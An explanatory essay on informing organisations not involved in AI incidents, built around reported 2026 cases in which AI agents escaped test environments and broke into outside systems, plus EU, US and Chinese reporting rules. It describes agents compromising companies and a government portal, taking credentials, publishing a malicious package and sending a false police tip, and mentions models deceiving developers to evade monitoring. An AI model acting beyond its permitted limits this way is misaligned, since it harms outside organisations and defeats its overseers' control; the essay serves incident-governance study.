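# Informing organisations not involved in an AI incident: reporting duties, voluntary notice and confidentiality

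## Who learns of an AI incident, and who does not

When an AI system causes harm, or does something its operators had ruled out, the first to learn of it are usually the developer, whoever was testing or using the system, and sometimes the organisation it harmed. Other organisations may run the same model, hire the same contractor or have the same weakness in their own systems. Informing them means warning them in time to check whether they are affected, protect themselves or help. This can happen through a legal duty, a central body that collects reports and passes them on, or direct exchange between companies. Aviation, nuclear power, public health and cybersecurity all have such arrangements, but those for AI are new and patchy.

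In July 2026 the developer Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity tests and found that its AI model Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude got out through a test environment that belonged to a contractor, Irregular. The environment should have had no internet access, but it had a live connection that neither company had noticed. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and that models from all three had compromised outside systems during its tests. Anthropic, which had found the fault, could not have learned this from its own records, but Irregular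 knew who else was exposed.

### Incidents, near misses and the organisations around them

An AI incident is an event in which the development, testing or use of an AI system causes harm or crosses a boundary that people have set for the system. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared existing definitions and found that they fall into two groups. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm. Statutes mostly use narrower terms with their own thresholds. The wide definition suits the question of who needs a warning. If a model escapes a sealed test environment but affects nothing outside it, anyone who relies on the same containment would still want to know.

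A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. If an engineer at Irregular had spotted the open connection an hour before the first test, that would have been a near miss, and other organisations could have learned much the same lesson without an incident occurring. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses as part of their safety monitoring, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

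Both terms refer to events, but other organisations usually share a condition with the affected one, such as a setting, a weakness or a recurring model behaviour. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report problems with AI systems, uses "flaw" for conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a safety or security policy. A flaw present at twenty companies can cause an incident at only one of them.

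An affected organisation is one whose systems, data, staff or customers the incident reached. It may not know it was affected. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. A non-involved organisation neither caused the incident nor was reached by it, but may share the exposure or have a part in the response. This label is provisional. In late July, Anthropic would presumably have seen OpenAI as a developer with no part in the affair, but a few days later OpenAI turned out to have an incident of its own. A warning that goes only to organisations with known damage will therefore miss some whose damage nobody has looked for yet.

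### Who might need a warning

Other developers have the clearest reason to be told of an AI incident, because models from different companies often share weaknesses. Longpre and colleagues describe "universal" flaws, which can affect many general-purpose models. They found that whoever receives a report of such a flaw does not, by default, pass it on, so the person who discovered it has to contact every developer separately.

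Deployers are companies that build another organisation's model into their own products. A deployer that hears of a problem can switch off a feature or restrict the model's permissions while the developer works on a repair. It may also hold evidence that the developer lacks. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident can be scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, with no single organisation able to see them all. They cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Warning deployers can therefore also prompt them to share what they know with the developer.

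Customers of the same supplier share a risk that has little to do with their models. Models from four developers went wrong in Irregular's tests, and they had the environment in common. The supplier could also be a cloud host or a data vendor. Because the supplier has the customer list, it is the natural one to notify them, though it also has the most to lose by doing so.

Owners of similar targets are the largest group and the hardest to reach. Claude got into the three organisations by basic means such as weak passwords and pages that required no login. In one of the tests it scanned about 9,000 targets before it compromised a company's application. In another it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems it had not chosen. Any company with the same weaknesses could have been affected instead, and the developer has no contract or regular contact with such companies.

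Finally, a regulator abroad or a cybersecurity agency at home cannot count on hearing of an incident, even though it may oversee exposed organisations that the first recipient of the report does not. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance index, gives separate scores for having an official reporting channel and for having formal arrangements to share incident information among institutions or notify the public. That separation is sensible because a government can easily set up a channel for receiving reports without arranging to pass the information on.

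### Four flows of information

Discussions of "disclosure" tend to conflate four kinds of communication. Notice to affected organisations covers what happened to them, in enough detail to limit the damage. A report to an authority is a formal account, which may be compulsory or voluntary and may stay confidential. Notice to non-involved organisations covers what they might be exposed to. Publication makes the information available to anyone, including people who want to exploit the flaw.

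A report to a regulator, a public post and direct notice cannot replace one another. A developer can file a complete report with a regulator on time and still leave every other exposed company uninformed. A public post helps only those readers who recognise their own situation in it. Anthropic used its post, in place of direct notice, to encourage other developers to review their tests. OpenAI did not have to rely on the post, because Irregular messaged the company about OpenAI's own case on 29 July, the day before the post appeared (OpenAI, 2026, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*).

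Cybersecurity practice divides these flows slightly differently. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, groups affected customers and regulators under "notification", and treats public communication and information sharing as separate categories. Information sharing is usually voluntary, and NIST recommends it because the same attacks often hit several organisations at once. NIST also includes coordination, in which everyone with a role in the response tells the others what they are doing and plan to do next. This has no counterpart among the four flows.

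For AI specifically, the most careful attempt at a distinction comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief of 12 May, separates three activities:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
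|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety and security | Containing the incident and repairing the damage |
| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a defined period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Several ways at once | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
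| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The Forum gives three practical reasons for the separation. Companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. If the law makes every anomaly reportable, serious cases will be lost among trivial ones, so near misses generally belong in voluntary channels. Finally, receiving reports does not give an authority the staff to act on them. The Forum has an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow, since broad ones would bind its members, and it runs its own voluntary sharing scheme. Its slides for a NIST workshop two days later add that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. Readers can discount the Forum's preference for narrow duties and still use the distinction, because it rests on observable differences in who sends what to whom.

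A warning to an organisation not involved in an incident does not fit neatly into information sharing, incident reporting or incident response. Information sharing, as the Forum describes it, generally anticipates future risks and does not wait for a defined event. A defined event does trigger incident reporting, but the report goes to an authority. Incident response is urgent, but it involves the developer's own teams, outside helpers and the affected parties. A warning after an incident also follows a specific event, but it goes to peers or strangers and may be useless in a month. In practice, a sharing scheme seems the most likely way to deliver it, provided that the scheme can move quickly and the exposed organisation belongs to it. The brief recognises the general danger that information may not reach those who most need it because nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it or acting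 on it.

### Fragmented awareness

Fragmented awareness means that several organisations each know part of what happened, but none knows what the others know or are doing. From 24 to 27 July 2026, for example, Anthropic had identified three intrusions but, by its own account, had yet to notify Irregular. Irregular knew which other developers it was testing models for. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

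Organisations often seem not to learn of AI incidents elsewhere. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, observes that developers and deployers have detailed logs of their own failures but little view of anyone else's, while academic groups and non-profits have a wider view but only from public information. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks advance information and incident sharing second in importance among its priorities because lessons about AI failures are currently "learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all". Longpre and colleagues found that eight of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed coordinate with other organisations in some way. However, they found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability.

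One kind of waste that results is duplicated response, where several organisations separately do work that needed doing only once. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they often had to fill in many different forms, asking for largely the same information, to alert everyone concerned by a single flaw. The forms in the survey had between seven and 53 fields. Some parallel work is useful, though. Each of Irregular's customers had good reason to go through its own test records, because those records differed, but only one investigation was needed to find out why the environment was connected to the internet.

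An omitted response is a needed action that nobody takes, because those able to take it do not know it is needed or assume that someone else will act. Longpre and colleagues describe how ignorance can lead to this. A researcher reports a flaw to one developer, which keeps the finding to itself for competitive reasons, and other vulnerable systems remain unfixed. Assumptions can have the same effect without any secrecy. A developer that discovers a contractor's error may reasonably assume that the contractor will warn its other customers, while the contractor reasonably assumes that they will read the developer's public statement, so neither warns them.

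### Knowing a fact and knowing that others know it

Telling more organisations about an incident informs them, but it does not settle who will act. To settle that, an organisation also needs to know something about what the others know.

Suppose two developers use the same faulty test environment, and each hears of the fault privately. Someone has to find the cause, and either could do it. If neither knows that the other has heard, both may investigate, and one investigation is wasted. If each then learns, again privately, that the other knows, each may leave the job to the other. Nobody then investigates, which is a worse result even though both developers have more information. To divide the work reliably, each needs to know that the other is aware of the fault and to have some idea of what the other intends to do about it.

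Joint action that involves a sacrifice is more demanding still. Suppose the safe course is for both developers to stop using the environment until the contractor has repaired it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes evaluations of this sort as typically taking 48 to 72 hours, shortly before a release, so a developer that pauses alone may fall behind its rival. Developer A might be willing to pause if developer B does, but A has no reason to expect this unless B knows of the fault. If B reasons in the same way, it will pause only if it expects A to, so A also has to know that B knows that A knows. Game theorists call this common knowledge when the chain continues indefinitely. For companies, an open exchange in which each confirms what it has heard and what it will do is normally close enough.

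NIST's category of coordination covers this exchange of current and planned activities, which a warning alone does not include. If five companies each receive a private message, they all learn the fact but not who else knows it. A single message that names all five recipients and sets out what the sender has already checked gives them some basis for deciding what remains to be done and by whom. It also discloses who is exposed, which is often what the companies wanted to keep quiet.

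## How news of the 2026 incidents spread

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had acted on outside organisations' systems without permission, mostly during training or tests. The companies' statements, along with documents from the Philadelphia police and the Australian government, show in some detail who knew what and when.

Several stages separate an incident from a general warning. Someone has to notice the event (detection) and work out whose system caused it (attribution). The developer then has to tell the affected organisation (notice), and somebody has to tell everyone else, which in 2026 usually meant publication. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, similarly argues that event, detection and notice have separate timelines. A developer that finds an incident in its own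 records normally detects and attributes it at the same time.

The dates below are all in 2026, and "unknown" marks a date that neither the developer's statement nor the press accounts of it give.

| Incident (developer) | Event | Detection | Attribution | Notice to affected organisation | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | About 11 July by Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
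| Medicare portal (OpenAI), Australian dates | 19 June | By 12 August | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| State Department forms (Anthropic) | May and August, days unknown | Late September | Late September | Unknown | 9 October |
| Three companies, Irregular's tests (Anthropic) | From April, days unknown | 24 July | 24 July | 27 July, one company not yet reached on 30 July | 30 July |
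| One company, Irregular's test (Meta) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |
| Three companies, Irregular's test (Google) | May, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, day unknown |

Five of the seven cases have enough dates to calculate at least some of the delays.

| Incident | Event to detection by the developer | Detection to notice | Notice to publication by the developer or affected organisation |
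|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days from the start of the breach | Same day | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 29 days | 14 days |
| Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| State Department | 4 to 5 months for the May forms, 2 months at most for the August ones | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's three companies | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days | 3 days |

Most of the detection dates come from the developers alone. OpenAI commissioned two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the Hugging Face breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so their review cannot confirm when OpenAI traced the breach or told Hugging Face. The notice dates are somewhat more reliable, because the organisation notified could contradict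 a false one. Philadelphia's police gave the same date as Anthropic, and Australian government records contain OpenAI's email.

### Two investigations of one breach

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, was the only affected organisation in the table known to have detected the intrusion itself. A group of OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face published what it knew on 16 July. It had already gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

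OpenAI read the notice as a customer of Hugging Face and, according to its technical report on the incident, contacted the company on 17 July to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarises an earlier OpenAI presentation that dated this contact to 16 July.) The two companies were therefore in touch for at least three days before either realised that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

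On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network. The next day, its staff came across Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had kept in a storage account at another company, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after finding that its attacker had taken them. Its investigation had also turned up an OpenAI server name and the same storage account. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

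The general notice of 16 July did not lead OpenAI to suspect its own agents. The companies made the connection when they compared details such as the credentials and account involved. Neither company has said when Hugging Face found the server name, but if it already had the name on 17 July, one more question that day might have established the connection.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to see the problem. In late May an internal team noticed agents with internet access they should not have had. On 27 June an alert led responders to a cybersecurity test in which agents were moving around the network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that a software service inside the research environment had been taken over. They shut it down, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response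 did not see the significance of the agents' communication with one another. The company concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation in May and the discovery of 20 July, so the nine days in the table give a somewhat too favourable picture of OpenAI.

OpenAI sent one outside notice before the breach. On 6 July it told JFrog, the supplier of the compromised service, about the flaw that the agents had used. The notice was prompt, but the agents got out two days later through a different flaw. The notice was also about JFrog's software, and a supplier told of a software flaw has no particular reason to warn anyone about AI agents. Other users of the software could get the information from JFrog's published fixes. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that by 28 July JFrog's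 release notes listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

More affected organisations emerged as the investigation went on. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to say that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and that it would continue to notify the owners of such services directly. It gave no dates for those notices.

### Late notices to governments

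The Medicare case began about three weeks before the Hugging Face breach but became known much later. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. It retrieved some non-public files, though apparently no patient records, and the agency did not notice.

OpenAI found the intrusion in August, when it searched its past training and test runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, while Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August. Time zones may explain the difference. The delay between breach and notice was 83 days in either country's local time. Press reports give 84 because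 they combine the American date of the breach, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email, 10 September.

For about 29 of those days, OpenAI knew and Services Australia did not. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

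Hugging Face had done roughly that in July, publishing three days after the attack ended, while it was still working out the effects on customers and partners. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company added findings about customer content on 27 July and on 30 July corrected its account of which third parties had been involved. Early notice can point to the wrong organisation for a while. That is a real problem, but it seems a smaller one than leaving an agency unaware of a security flaw in its portal for a month.

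OpenAI had sent its email to a public inbox for security tips, and nobody at Services Australia opened it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only on 19 September. That day, a member of the responsible minister's staff texted to ask whether anyone had brought in the institute. Services Australia's security chief replied that nobody had, because the initial effort had gone into verifying and fixing the problem.

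The institute and the coordinator were not involved in the incident but had an obvious part in the response, and they waited nine days for a message that had already reached their own government. Part of the two-week delay between notice and publication was deliberate. The security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

Anthropic's cases with American authorities involved less intrusion, but the delays were similar. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam, so investigators never saw it. According to the police chronology in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, notified the department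 on 7 October and met its officials the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the department had not known about the tip until then, and found it when it went back through its tip records.

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. They heard after 81 days, and most of the delay came from the 72 days that passed before Anthropic found the tip. The remaining nine days were still a long time to confirm the contents of a web form and make a phone call.

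It is less clear when the State Department learned of the visa forms. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form submitted the real one on a State Department website. As Hoefer describes, it filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development, said that Anthropic had discovered its latest incidents in late September and disclosed them to the Force on 9 October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes that statement and adds Anthropic's assurance that it had notified each agency involved, but gives no date for the State Department. Philadelphia's police heard two days before the White House did. Anthropic's public report left out the names of the outside organisations, at the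 request of some of them, so the agencies it had contacted knew more than the report's readers.

### The tests that Irregular ran

The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases in the table all involved the contractor Irregular. So did a second OpenAI case, which OpenAI reported on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Press coverage sometimes merges this case with the Hugging Face attack. For example, ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) names Irregular's test environment as the source of all the incidents known at the time, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own test environment.

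Irregular messaged OpenAI two days after Anthropic had notified the contractor. At least one of Irregular's other clients therefore received a private warning one day before the public one.

It is much less clear what Irregular told Meta. In a letter demanding answers from Meta, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the company's disclosure to 5 August. Earlier that day the technology news site The Information had reported the incident from unnamed sources, according to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. The article may have pushed Meta to disclose the incident, or Meta may have been about to do so anyway. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The press accounts do not establish when the test took place, when the incident was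 discovered, or whether Meta had told the company its model broke into.

Irregular's public comments do not show whether it warned all its clients. A spokesperson described Meta's incident as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and added that there were "no current open issues", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. Irregular also promised a white paper on containment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Irregular had cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. That would protect every client in future tests, including any that Irregular had not warned, but it would not inform clients whose earlier tests had gone wrong or companies that a model had broken into in May.

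Google's case came out last. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had broken into three companies, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. ETV Bharat's report connects the case to Irregular. Since the news came out in September, Google would have known by July or early August. Irregular was messaging OpenAI at about that time, so it may have informed all its clients in one round. This is a guess based on timing, and no reported statement from either company confirms it. It is also not known whether Google privately warned the three companies during those two months, in which case the delay affected only outsiders.

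### What prompted developers to search their records

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that after the Hugging Face case developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously "discovered or disclosed". The phrase covers both incidents that developers had missed and incidents they knew about but had not disclosed. A disclosure teaches a rival about its own systems only if it leads the rival to find an incident it had missed, though other organisations also benefit when a rival admits an incident it already knew about.

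Anthropic's July review is the best evidence for the first kind of effect. Anthropic says it began the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July and looked for the same problem, models reaching the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. It started on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found all three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 test runs, and the oldest incident had been in Anthropic's records since April. Anthropic evidently had the data and the means to search them, but had lacked a reason to look. Its account credits a competitor and the dates fit, which makes it more believable even though it flatters the company's own diligence.

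OpenAI's post prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular then told OpenAI about a second incident involving OpenAI's models. This took eight days. OpenAI learned of the second incident because it had published the post, although it could hardly have planned on that.

The other cases offer weaker support. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion during a review it began after the Hugging Face incident, so the search was prompted by its own incident rather than someone else's disclosure. Kwon said in October that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. In the statement quoted by the press, Meta did not say what led it to discover its incident. According to the reports, Google spoke in September because a newspaper had asked, but they do not cover how it found out.

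Anthropic's discoveries in late September came shortly after OpenAI disclosed six further incidents. Press accounts of Anthropic's October report do not connect the two, and Anthropic already had its own reasons to keep looking. This leaves one developer that has clearly said another's publication made it search, and one private notice that is known to have revealed an incident to a third party's client. Two cases are a small sample, but the first search found three break-ins within two days.

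### Failing to detect and failing to tell

A duty to notify affected organisations only helps once the developer knows what happened, and in the four cases below most of the delay came before then. If such a duty had applied and every developer had complied within the hour, Services Australia would have heard 54 days after the breach instead of 83, a worthwhile gain, and Philadelphia's police would have heard after 72 days instead of 81. The earliest of the three companies in the Anthropic case would have heard three days sooner, out of a delay of roughly three or four months, and Hugging Face would have heard hours sooner at most.

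These figures probably understate the detection problem, because the table includes only incidents that someone found. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that the four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He puts the true number at over 80. That is his own tally, and his company is in the security business, but it would be surprising if the developers had found everything.

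Evidence can also be lost when detection is slow. The same article notes that organisations typically keep security logs for 90 days. Services Australia heard roughly a week before that period would have ended. The first company affected in Anthropic's case heard after between 88 and 117 days, and may by then have deleted the records that would show what the model did. The developer still has its own logs, but they cannot show everything that happened on the company's systems.

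The affected organisations did not detect much either, and this was not limited to the two unaware companies in Anthropic's case. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for its delay and said Australia's investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. When the victim cannot see an intrusion, it may be possible to find it only in the developer's records.

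A legal duty might improve detection indirectly, if companies searched harder for fear of missing a deadline. It could also weaken detection, because a company that does not look for incidents never triggers the deadline. OpenAI's early signals do not fit either view well. Its staff saw parts of the problem in May, June and early July, but they probably did not know enough to trigger a duty to warn Hugging Face, which the agents had not yet breached.

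News of another organisation's incident shortened detection in 2026, when OpenAI's post prompted Anthropic to go back through its own records. Warning organisations that believe they are uninvolved may prompt similar checks and so speed up detection, whereas notice to an affected organisation comes only after detection.

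## What laws and official guidance require

Very few laws require anyone to warn organisations that were not involved in an AI incident. Statutes on AI incidents mostly require developers to report to an authority, so what other organisations learn depends on what that authority must or may pass on. In Europe, some companies also have to warn their customers.

The table compares the main rules. Most deadlines are outer limits that run from the moment the company becomes aware of the incident.

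| Rules | Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline | What the recipient must or may pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Provider to the national authority where the incident occurred | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Must notify the Commission and, in fundamental-rights cases, the bodies that protect those rights |
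| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No duty to inform other developers |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | May send reports to the governor, legislature, state agencies and federal government; must produce an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
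| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (both from 2027) | Same definition as California's | Frontier developer to the state | 72 hours | No duty to inform other developers |
| EU NIS2 directive, Article 23 | Significant cybersecurity incident or threat | Covered company to a national response team or authority, and in some cases to its customers | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 for a fuller notification; customers without undue delay | Must inform other affected member states where appropriate; may inform the public |
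| US federal practices 8–10 (voluntary) | Agent takes significant uninstructed actions against its operator's controls, or nearly does | Developer or tester to affected parties, government, business partners and the public | None fixed | No duty |
| White House demand, October 2026 | AI security incident | Developer to the government and affected parties | Immediately | Not specified |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

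The AI Act's general reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a medical device. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Article 73 concerns reports to authorities, so it would not have directly helped Services Australia, which waited without an initial report while OpenAI finished its own investigation.

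Those authorities must pass some of the information on to other public bodies. They must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. They must also take appropriate measures within seven days under the EU's general market surveillance rules, through which national authorities exchange rapid alerts about dangerous products. Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws generally have to report only fundamental-rights incidents under Article 73, so reports of similar failures may go to different authorities.

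The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the reporting route for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Providers of these systems will report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI. The AI Office must promptly send the relevant information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. For example, if an American developer has its representative in Dublin and its recruitment tool causes harm in Lisbon, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority. It need not inform the Portuguese authority, which would have been the first to hear under Article 73, but it can still do so and presumably often would.

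The Act also requires companies along the supply chain to inform one another. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers.

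Article 20 comes close to a duty to warn non-involved organisations. If one hospital reports that a diagnostic tool has failed and the provider concludes that the tool does not meet the Act's requirements, other hospitals using it should be told before they have an incident of their own. However, the duty is triggered by the system's non-compliance, not by the incident. If a compliant system caused harm because a contractor had configured it badly, the provider might not have to notify anyone under Article 20. The provider also would not have to tell a competitor whose product had the same weakness.

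Article 25 requires suppliers of components to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus adds fines for breaches of this requirement. The agreement could oblige a supplier to report problems it has seen at other customers, but the Act does not require this.

These duties will not take effect for some time. The EU AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postpones the rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 20, 25 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It does not postpone the chapter containing the reporting duty in Article 73. But that article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are postponed,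 so in practice the reporting duty seems to start on the same dates.

Official guidance has also been slow. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) did not appear until 26 September and asked for comments on a draft. The draft leaves out general-purpose models with systemic risk, which have their own reporting duty.

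### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Models with "systemic risk" are roughly the most capable general-purpose ones, including those involved in the 2026 break-ins. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required their providers to track serious incidents and report relevant information about them, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. Providers must also inform national authorities "as appropriate".

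A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, adds fixed deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined.

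The code explicitly names cybersecurity breaches, which makes it more useful than Article 55 alone to an authority that wants to know about break-ins. The code does not require a signatory to send the same report to other signatories.

### State laws in the US, and China's rules

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. All three define a "critical safety incident" the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines this definition in detail. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury in the mildest case to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in the most severe.

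The remaining category covers incidents in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Such an incident counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena say that the laws require even a qualifying report to include little more than the date and a brief summary. A reader at another company would learn that something had gone wrong but probably not how, so passing on the report would be of limited use. California can send reports to other parts of government, and its yearly summary will combine incidents and remove identifying details. The summary may show a trend, but it will arrive too late to help anyone check a faulty test environment. Arnold and Llerena also criticise some state laws, mentioning Illinois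 in particular, for restricting the sharing of assessments that states collect on how companies use their models internally.

China sets shorter deadlines in its general cybersecurity rules. Its measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report the more serious incidents within one hour and most other network operators to do so within four hours. An AI incident falls under these measures only if it harms networks or data. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services also require providers that discover illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Both sets of rules, like the American ones, require organisations to inform the government.

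### Voluntary federal practices and a White House demand

The US has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model. A September 2026 explainer carried by the broadcaster CNA lists narrower rules that may apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of their personal data. A company whose model escapes a test without harming investors or exposing personal data may have nothing to disclose under either rule.

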